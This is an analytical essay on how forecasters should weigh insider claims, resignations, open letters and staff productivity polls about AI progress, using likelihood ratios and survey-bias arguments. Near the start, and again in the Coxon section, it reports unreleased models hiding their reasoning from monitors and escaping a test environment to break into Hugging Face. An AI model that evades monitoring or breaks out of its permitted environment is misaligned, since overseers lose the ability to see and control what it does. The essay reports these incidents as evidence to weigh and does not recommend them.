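Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers. She adds that these models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Public events already supported the claim of a large lead. Alpöge used an unreleased Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. If the claim were false, one would expect the companies' most impressive recent results to have come from public models. A forecaster who had followed these events might already have put the claim at 90%, and Mills's report,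 with a likelihood ratio of 2, would then raise it only to 95%. Mills gives no benchmark scores or time horizons for the size of the lead.

The claim about control is more serious, and a forecaster is less likely to have believed it already. According to Mills's sources, the models have become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources described models hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them. OpenAI had already acknowledged that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

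If the companies had their models reasonably well under control, safety teams would still design tests to make models misbehave, the models would fail some of them, and worried staff would tell reporters about the failures. So a well-informed source might say something like this even when the claim is false. If the chance of access is 90%, s₁ = 0.8, s₀ = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 2.4, the same as for the anonymous post whose author had only an even chance of access. A forecaster who started at 40% would move to about 62%.

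More sources with access would help little here compared with knowing how often the models failed, on which tests, and whether the failure rate had risen since the previous model. Mills reports none of this. Her sources also disagree about what the failures mean. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

Mills reports that "many employees" no longer believe the models can be released safely. Suppose the two companies together employ 5,000 people. If only 5% held this view, that would be 250 people, about ten times as many as Mills needed. Her article would therefore be nearly as likely to appear if 5% of staff were worried as if 50% were. It is good evidence against the idea that hardly anyone is worried, but almost no evidence about whether most staff are. The headline, "models too powerful to ever release", also goes further than the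 article, which describes people still debating what to do with future models.

Mills gives no earlier figure to show whether opinion has changed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at the companies began to shift in June. This is only his impression of his own acquaintances, but it does give a date for the change.

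Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. Press officers often avoid answering a charge whether or not it's true, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence. It is strongest on the question of control, because a company confident in its own tests would have had good reason to mention them. IBTimes UK points out that the article also includes no response from executives to employees' fear that executives will put profits before safety.

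Anthropic's spokesperson offered one concrete fact, that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. This may be the most useful sentence in the article for somebody forecasting training schedules, because it comes from the company on the record and describes something that had already happened.

The article should slightly raise a forecast of what the best internal model can do, but perhaps lower a forecast of what the public will be able to use next summer, because the same worries that make the models sound impressive could lead the companies to hold them back or train their successors more slowly.

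### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

Two years earlier, anonymous insiders seemed to be saying the opposite. In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters all reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from larger pretraining runs. The best-known example was Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, told Reuters on the record that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman posted on X that "there is no wall".

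The narrow claim, that pretraining was yielding less than before, seems to have been largely right. By February 2025, Kokotajlo was referring to "the pretraining slowdown" as an established event. In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated in the same Redwood Research post that pretraining was progressing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. His estimate only partly confirms the claim, because it compares pretraining with other sources of progress rather than with its own past. OpenAI's later perplexity figures are also relevant.

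Many readers wrongly drew the broader conclusion that AI progress as a whole was about to stall. Greenblatt estimates that METR's 50% time horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months during 2025. Much of that improvement came from reasoning models such as o1, which companies train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts). Readers could have seen this possibility without inside information, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months before the press reports appeared, and the reporters described the companies' turn towards such methods.

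The mistake was to treat evidence about one input as evidence about the total. A forecaster can believe the sources completely and still barely change her forecast of overall progress. Suppose she put the probability that pretraining gains were slowing at 30% before the reports and 75% after, a large update. She thinks overall progress has a 60% chance of slowing if pretraining does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Her probability of an overall slowdown then rises from 39% to 52.5%. If she had taken reasoning models more seriously, she might have put those two chances at 45% and 35%, and the same reports would have moved her only from 38% to 42.5%.

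Even careful forecasters can let a report like this influence them indirectly. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, citing mainly an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmark scores and real work. He added that he probably found the argument convincing because events like the pretraining slowdown had shaped his intuitions. The slowdown therefore affected his forecast, though he never assigned it a likelihood ratio. That doesn't make 2028 a worse median than 2027, and nobody can yet say which was closer.

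The slowdown also mattered more for some forecasts than for others. Greenblatt thinks AI systems' judgement, such as knowing which research idea to pursue, improves mostly through pretraining, except in areas where companies apply a lot of reinforcement learning. If he's right, the 2024 reports were a good reason to push back forecasts of when AI could run a research programme, but little reason to change forecasts of when it would complete long programming tasks with easily checked results.

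## Why insiders speak, exaggerate or stay silent

A forecaster judging how often an insider would make a false claim needs some idea of what the insider gains or loses by making it. Insiders have many motives, and some affect claims about the pace of progress differently from claims about danger. Readers who dismiss what people at AI companies say as hype will therefore sometimes be wrong, as will readers who assume insiders know best and adopt their dates.

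| Motive | Likely effect on claims about progress | Likely effect on claims about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and fundraising | Exaggeration | Usually understatement |
| Recruitment | Exaggeration | Mixed, since some recruits want candour about risk |
| Influence on regulation | Exaggeration by those who want rules, understatement by those who don't | The same |
| Sincere alarm | Emphasis on rapid progress | Emphasis on the worst outcomes |
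| Standing among peers | Drift towards colleagues' views | The same |
| Loyalty | Preference for the employer's account | Understatement |
| Confidentiality duties | Silence about details | Silence about details |
| Fear of dismissal | Silence about unreleased work | Silence, especially about the employer's failings |

Staff who own shares in AI companies have a large financial motive to encourage investors to expect rapid progress. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. The companies also have to list risks in the prospectus they give investors. A warning there is weak evidence of what executives believe, because investors can sue over a danger the company left out, while listing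 one that never materialises does it little harm.

Some insiders may understate their fears in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable but express fear in private. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces his post. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Both men are alarmed, and colleagues who share their fears are probably more likely to confide in them.

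The prospect of regulation can give a company reason to raise alarm about AI or to avoid doing so. Alarm may help a large company win rules that burden its smaller rivals, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what its researchers could publish.

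Loyalty affects which insiders a forecaster hears from. Buck Shlegeris says the company researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. A forecaster may therefore learn less about unreleased capabilities from a conscientious friend than from a careless acquaintance.

### How much information survives a known bias

A listener can't correct for an insider's known exaggeration by subtracting it if the insider expects her to. If the listener subtracts 0.1 from whatever the insider says, he will add 0.2, and she will then have to subtract 0.2. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what the two can still communicate through cheap talk.

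Suppose an insider knows what share of a company's research tasks its internal model can do, while a listener thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The listener wants her estimate to be exactly right, but the insider wants it to be 0.1 above the truth. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between her estimate and the estimate that person wants.

He can't credibly report an exact number, but he may be able to say "low" or "high". Call the dividing line *c*. On hearing "low" she estimates the middle of the lower range, c/2, and on hearing "high" she estimates (1 + c)/2. For the line to hold, an insider whose true value is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages. He wants her to believe c + 0.1, so that number must lie halfway between her two estimates:

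c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

This gives c = 0.3. The insider says "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and she estimates 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.25, he would like her to believe 0.35. He says "below 0.3" because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

Three messages are impossible here. The derivation in Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) implies that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would then need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available.

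The two messages still reduce the listener's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. A smaller bias would allow more messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more would allow no useful communication. Someone who ignores every insider with shares in the company is treating each of them as if their bias were at least 0.25.

A report of "low" also narrows the range of possibilities more than a report of "high" does. People who want to impress tell us more when they admit something unimpressive than when they claim something impressive, which was one reason to take the 2024 reports of disappointing pretraining seriously.

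This is the best case. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. The calculation also assumes that she knows the size and direction of his bias. She can protect herself somewhat by asking several people, and Lu (2017) finds that it helps to consult speakers whose biases are small and opposite. An AI company's shareholder and a safety campaigner are often such a pair on questions of danger, but both may want her to expect rapid progress in capabilities, so their agreement about capabilities is less reassuring.

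### Wanting to look well informed

Some speakers don't care what the listener believes about AI as long as she thinks they are well informed. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found in several papers published in 2006 that this motive also stops people from reporting honestly.

Suppose everyone agrees that a company has a 10% chance of a breakthrough this year. An employee then sees private evidence that a breakthrough is coming. Such evidence points the right way 70% of the time, whether or not a breakthrough is coming, so the chance is now 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. If colleagues will judge her by whether her prediction comes true, she should still predict "no breakthrough", which is 79% likely to be right. She would have predicted the same without the evidence, so nobody learns from her that the chance has doubled.

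The pressure reverses in a contest that only the best forecaster wins. Repeating the consensus would mean sharing any success with everybody else, so contestants exaggerate whatever sets them apart. An employee talking to her manager is probably closer to the first situation, and someone posting anonymously to win followers is probably closer to the second.

The consensus also differs from place to place. At a company where most people expect very rapid progress, a short timeline is the safe answer to give. An employee there may keep quiet about experiments that are going badly, just as an academic elsewhere may keep quiet about a surprising success, because the results go against what colleagues expect.

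### Executives' forecasting records

Executives' public forecasts can at least be checked once their dates arrive. In December 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla would achieve complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis in 2020. Tesla launched a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, about seven and a half years after the date in his first forecast, and an employee still rode in each car as a safety monitor.

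Musk had a commercial reason for optimism, since Tesla was already selling customers a "Full Self-Driving" package, but a forecaster can use his record without knowing his motive. In most of those years he said full autonomy was about a year away or would arrive by the end of the current year. Someone who says "next year" every year would say it whether or not it was true, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A consistent error would be easier to correct. If an executive's projects always took twice as long as promised, a forecaster could double the next estimate.

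Dario Amodei's record is harder to score because his forecasts had different targets. In 2023 he said that AI able to seem like a generally well-educated human during an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In February 2025 he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Some critics say he is pushing back his date as Musk has, though holding a good conversation is much easier than doing original science, and current models arguably meet the first target.

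In March 2025, Amodei made a more specific prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In a July 2026 comment preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a year earlier he had still written his own code and used Claude for suggestions, but that he now wrote none. In Cloud's case, Amodei was right about the direction but somewhat early on the date. One researcher's experience can't show whether the prediction held across Anthropic, let alone the industry.

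Outsiders have underestimated AI progress. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, though it could probably already do so. A forecaster who moves executives' predicted dates later to allow for optimism should also move the dates from such surveys earlier.

### The open letter of July 2026

Cloud's comment accompanied his signature on "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed by the time it appeared on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and did not call for a pause.

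A signature is stronger evidence that someone believes a statement when signing it puts them at risk. Most signatories of this statement risked little. Amodei signed, and so did Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore agreeing with their own leaders. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have feared consequences, while others may have wanted privacy.

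The letter is good evidence that many staff, including senior ones, think dangerously fast progress is possible, but poor evidence of when they expect it. Someone who gives such progress a 5% chance could sensibly sign, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how far the signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Michael Tontchev of Meta expects superhuman AI within three to ten years.

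Some of the comments are more useful to a forecaster than the number of signatures. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and had "significantly increased our rate of progress". He is describing something he has seen, but he gives no figure and shares his colleagues' interest in the company's success.

Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the list's 1,386 signatories at the time made up about 8–10% of staff at the leading companies, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never got round to it. At launch, 533 signatories came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. This split probably reflects the companies' cultures more than what their staff have seen.

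### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had also signed the letter, gave up much more to make his point. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff had to stay for six before their equity vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before receiving any, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he is sincere. Anthropic shares are worth more to someone who expects the company to thrive and the world to carry on than to someone who fears that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Someone faking Coxon's beliefs would therefore have given up shares he valued more than Coxon valued his. The resignation post had over 115 million views within days, but Coxon could hardly have counted on that.

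Coxon's sincerity doesn't reveal how much private evidence he had. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. In *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, he says one of the things that shook him was METR's public report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A forecaster who had already taken that report into account would count it twice if she also updated fully on Coxon's alarm.

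Two Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, called him "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That decade runs to 2036, while Coxon was writing about the years up to 2030, so Hubinger's estimate doesn't confirm Coxon's date. The other employee, Marks, said he agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Both men kept their jobs and were speaking about a danger that their employer also acknowledges, so they risked much less than Coxon gave up.

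Public resignations also come disproportionately from people who can afford to quit. Coxon had OpenAI equity to fall back on, and Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited until their stock vested. An equally worried colleague with children and a large unvested grant may stay. People who leave because they find progress disappointing have little reason to announce it, and few journalists would cover it if they did. Forecasters therefore can't tell from a run of alarmed resignations whether alarm is spreading among staff without also counting how many worried people stay and how many people leave for reasons other than worry.

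### What contracts and the law allow

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, the company abandoned them and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo had said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

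The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously, and that the group wanted companies to give up any agreement forbidding criticism over risks.

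California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives limited protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. These developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of SB 53, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

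SB 53 does not protect someone who tells a journalist or forecaster that a training run has gone extraordinarily well. Most private evidence about the pace of progress is of this kind, so ordinary confidentiality duties still apply to it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would protect more people nationwide, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

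Confidentiality duties also make silence hard to interpret. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes older models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models a listener can treat silence as bad news, because anyone with good news would have shared it. That reasoning fails if the speaker has signed a contract not to share good or bad news.

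### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to the Wall Street Journal article, the company had been investigating a leak after The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Investigators suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages with him.

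OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It has not publicly specified what they mishandled. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says his job included communicating with METR, and that the company told him, without details or anything in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had done so. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal from which he had removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

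Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company dealing with a real breach might keep the details private for legal reasons, but a company looking for a pretext would also be vague. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the researchers' parting recommendations, which include working with outside auditors and keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. thezvi points out that OpenAI would say so whether or not it agreed, so the statement is little evidence that it does.

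The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Less than three weeks later he had lost his job, and he says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

Such fear makes the remaining rumours less reliable, because it silences people with access but not people who are guessing. In the earlier example of an anonymous post whose author had an even chance of access, the likelihood ratio was 2.4. If insiders become half as likely to speak, whether the claim is true or false, and uninformed people post as often as before, the ratio falls to (0.2 + 0.2)/(0.025 + 0.2), or about 1.8. A forecaster who started at 20% should then move to 31% instead of 37.5% after seeing the same post.

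## What staff polls and interviews can show

A company that asks all its staff the same question can hear from people who would never talk to a reporter. It also learns how many employees disagree, which readers of a press report seldom learn. But honest employees can still be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, and their answers depend heavily on how the company asks.

### The Slack polls at Anthropic

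In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR gave these figures in its assessment of the company, drawing on interviews and informal polls in the company's Slack. The Indian Express's report of the figures gives neither the exact question nor the number of people who answered.

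Without those details, it is hard to know what the figure of 12 means. The Indian Express describes it as an average for productivity, while Infobae reports that staff thought they could work "up to" 12 times faster. A maximum of 12 would be much less impressive than an average of 12, and people can work faster without producing more of value.

One extreme answer can pull a poll's average far from what everyone else reported. If nine people report a gain of 3 and a tenth reports 93, the mean is 12 but the median is 3. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, is about 4.2.

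METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. Someone who picks a number quickly may not consider what it implies. A twelvefold gain means that last month's work would have taken a year without AI, and fewer people might have claimed that if they had been asked in those terms. Redwood Research raised the same doubt about an earlier claim that Mythos made staff four times as productive, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

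Selection bias probably raised the figure too. Employees who find a new internal model useful are more likely to keep using it, so a poll of its users leaves out many of those the model helped least.

People may also copy their colleagues, since voters in a chat channel can often see earlier answers. Suppose the first person says 12 and the next four privately believe 4, but each of them answers halfway between their own belief and the average so far. They say 8, 7, 6.5 and about 6.2. The poll's average is 7.9, while the average of the five private beliefs is 5.6. The last four answers are also close together, which makes them look like independent agreement.

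The change between polls might be more informative than either number. If staff always overstate their gains by the same factor, a rise from 6 to 12 is a real doubling. But the second group was using a different model, may have included different people, and probably had higher expectations. Asking the same people each time would remove only the difference in who responded.

Quick polls can be more useful when the respondents know the subject and somebody can later check the answer. In one informal poll, 10 to 12 METR staff forecast how long the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. They gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. If their uncertainty was roughly symmetrical when measured in doublings, this implies a median of about 22 hours.

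METR has since put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which almost settles the lower threshold. The higher one may never be settled, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The poll is also small enough for one person's answer to shift the average. If one of 12 people had said 90% instead of 20%, the average would have risen by about 6 percentage points.

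### From one person's speedup to the company's

METR also discounted the Slack polls because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. Part of the difference arises within each person's own work. For example, an assistant that speeds up only coding leaves a person's other tasks taking as long as before.

Suppose AI makes 80% of an employee's work 12 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 80/12 + 20, or 26.7 hours, so the job gets done 3.75 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20 hours would limit the overall speedup to 5 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

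| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job if that share goes 6 times faster | Whole job if it goes 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.0 times | 3.75 times |
| 95% | 4.8 times | 7.7 times |

The speedup that staff report in a poll can double without much change in total output. If their answers cover only the tasks that AI helps with, and those tasks make up 80% of the work, going from a 6-fold to a 12-fold speedup makes the whole job a quarter faster. This correction doesn't apply if staff meant all their work, including meetings and thinking, so pollsters have to specify which speedup they are asking about.

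AI can also create new work that it doesn't speed up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If checking AI output added 10 hours to the job in the example, the job would take 36.7 hours and the speedup would fall from 3.75 to 2.7.

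Waiting for training runs widens the gap further. Suppose half the time between one model and the next goes on staff work, which becomes 3.75 times faster, and half goes on waiting for training runs, which staff cannot shorten. The new time is 0.5/3.75 + 0.5 = 0.63 of the old one, so the company produces new models about 1.6 times faster. An employee could truthfully report that AI makes most tasks 12 times faster even though the company's models are improving at less than twice the old rate.

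For the same reason, the Slack figure doesn't contradict METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The baselines also differ. Staff compared their current work with having no AI at all, whereas METR compared the company's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when staff already used AI tools.

In passages thezvi quotes, METR described its surveys and interviews as consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but also as "challenging to interpret". They are consistent with other speeds too. Suppose an average answer of 10 or more had a 60% chance of appearing if the pace had doubled, and a 45% chance if it had risen by only 30%. The likelihood ratio would be 1.3, so a forecaster who gave the doubling a 40% chance and the smaller rise 60% would raise the doubling to 47%. The poll would be much stronger evidence against the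 idea that AI barely helps Anthropic's staff.

### Developers who were slower than they thought

METR had reason to distrust self-reports. In the first half of 2025, it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

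The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect even though they had just done the work. They weren't trying to impress investors or protect an employer, so insiders can make this kind of error even without a motive to exaggerate.

The 19% figure describes experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, so it is not a valid estimate for late 2026. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

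METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to record how long a task had taken.

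Selection probably biased the Slack polls and METR's experiment in opposite directions. The polls probably missed people who gained little from the new model, while the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. The true effect for these developers could be well above 18%, but METR calls its data only very weak evidence of how much higher it is.

There is no single way to correct other self-reports by the error from the first trial. The developers thought a task took 0.80 of its normal time when it really took 1.19, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's reported 12-fold gain by 1.5 gives 8. Alternatively, the developers underestimated their time by 39 percentage points. A 12-fold gain means taking about 8% of the normal time, and adding 39 points makes that 47%, a gain of only 2.1. The trial is a good reason to doubt self-reports, but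 it provides no reason to prefer one of these corrections over the other, so it is a poor basis for adjusting them.

### What a structured survey adds

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. That is more than twice the 130 people in the Slack poll that Anthropic published with Mythos. METR (2026) asked about speed and also asked three questions about value, meaning what the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable.

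In one question, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them. In the third, they estimated value as a fraction. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question.

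METR illustrates how the gap can arise with an academic who spends 10% of a week making a website with AI. The website would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest of the week's work is unchanged. Without AI, the same output would have needed 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic appears to work 3.9 times faster. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website, and the research may be no further along.

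In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported a 50% gain in productivity. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* adds that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Some of that work may have been valuable research that had previously been too expensive, so a forecaster can't simply subtract it from the gain. But treating all of it as saving the time it would have taken by hand exaggerates the gain.

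METR worded its question about the fraction of value that came from AI so that the answers would roughly correspond to those about months. For example, someone whose month of work would have taken two months without AI should have said that AI accounted for half the value. The two sets of answers still differed noticeably, so some respondents were probably guessing or had understood the questions differently.

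METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such claims are wrong, and neither person had access to Anthropic's internal models. Still, these are the claims most like the Slack figure, and this was the only check available.

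The survey also had selection problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 each on average, which may have attracted some less opinionated people. METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to staff remembering the 2025 trial and lowering their estimates towards the truth, but they may have lowered them too far, or may do work that AI helps with less.

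Respondents also put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. There is reason to doubt their memory of March 2025, because developers in METR's trial, which was under way then, were working more slowly with AI, though they were a different group from the survey's respondents. If METR questions the same respondents again in 2027, it can check whether their gains have grown as much as they expected, though both numbers will still be self-reports.

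### Wording and selection in surveys of AI researchers

Surveys about the future are just as sensitive to wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and included two questions about nearly the same event. The first was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. The second was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

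Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. AI researchers' forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than their date for every task, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "every task" makes people think about general intelligence, while "every occupation" makes them picture a surgeon or a priest and look for reasons a machine couldn't do the job. A journalist could accurately report either that AI researchers expect full automation in the 2040s or that they expect it in the next century, depending on the question cited.

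A forecaster comparing a company's staff with outsiders should therefore check that both groups answered the same question. If staff answered the question about tasks and outsiders answered the one about occupations, the wording alone could produce a gap of several decades, which a reader might mistake for the effect of private evidence.

Poll results also depend on who is asked. In an older collection of predictions, the median person working on general AI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that some of this gap probably comes from the selection Lifland suspected, in which optimists are more likely to enter the field and especially to work on general AI. AI Impacts also found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI researchers of some kind, so published forecasts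 overrepresent optimists.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the specialists may have known more, so two decades is closer to an upper limit on the bias than an estimate of it. The missed forecast about simple Python programs suggests that a group can contain too many optimists and still be more accurate than everyone else.

Selection affects companies as well as fields. A staff survey that finds short timelines is weak evidence if the company recruits people who already hold them. The same result would be stronger evidence at a company that hires people to sell advertising. At a company that recruits people with short timelines, a change of opinion among existing staff is better evidence, particularly if they began with longer timelines than their colleagues.

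### What interviews add

An interviewer can ask staff what they did last week, what made it faster and what slowed it down. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR held about 15 interviews with key staff on a range of topics agreed beforehand, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and to a lesser extent by contributing on its own.

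If a poll covers only a productivity multiple, forecasters can't tell from it whether AI is assisting people or doing research alone, which affects how they should extend the trend. As long as AI mostly assists people, human attention limits how much it can add. If models start completing research projects alone, that limit weakens, and progress could accelerate without any jump in the productivity individual employees report. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

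Conversations can also explain why a number is wrong. In METR's second developer experiment, the recorded times could not show which tasks developers had kept out of it. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR can't estimate the size of the bias from one such remark, but it can learn the direction of the bias and what to ask the other developers.

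Interviews are a poor way to measure how common an opinion is. Fifteen senior people can't represent a company of thousands, and they may agree because they attend the same meetings. An employer that helps choose them can influence the result even if no one says anything false. The interviewer's wording can also bias the answers. Asking "How much has AI accelerated your work?" presupposes that it has, while asking "What did you finish last week, and how?" lets the employee describe a week when it didn't.

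A forecaster should therefore give more weight to an interviewee's account of particular events than to their estimate of the overall speedup. Colleagues or records could confirm that a model designed and ran a particular experiment without help, but they usually can't confirm a claim like "We're going 12 times faster".

### A better staff survey

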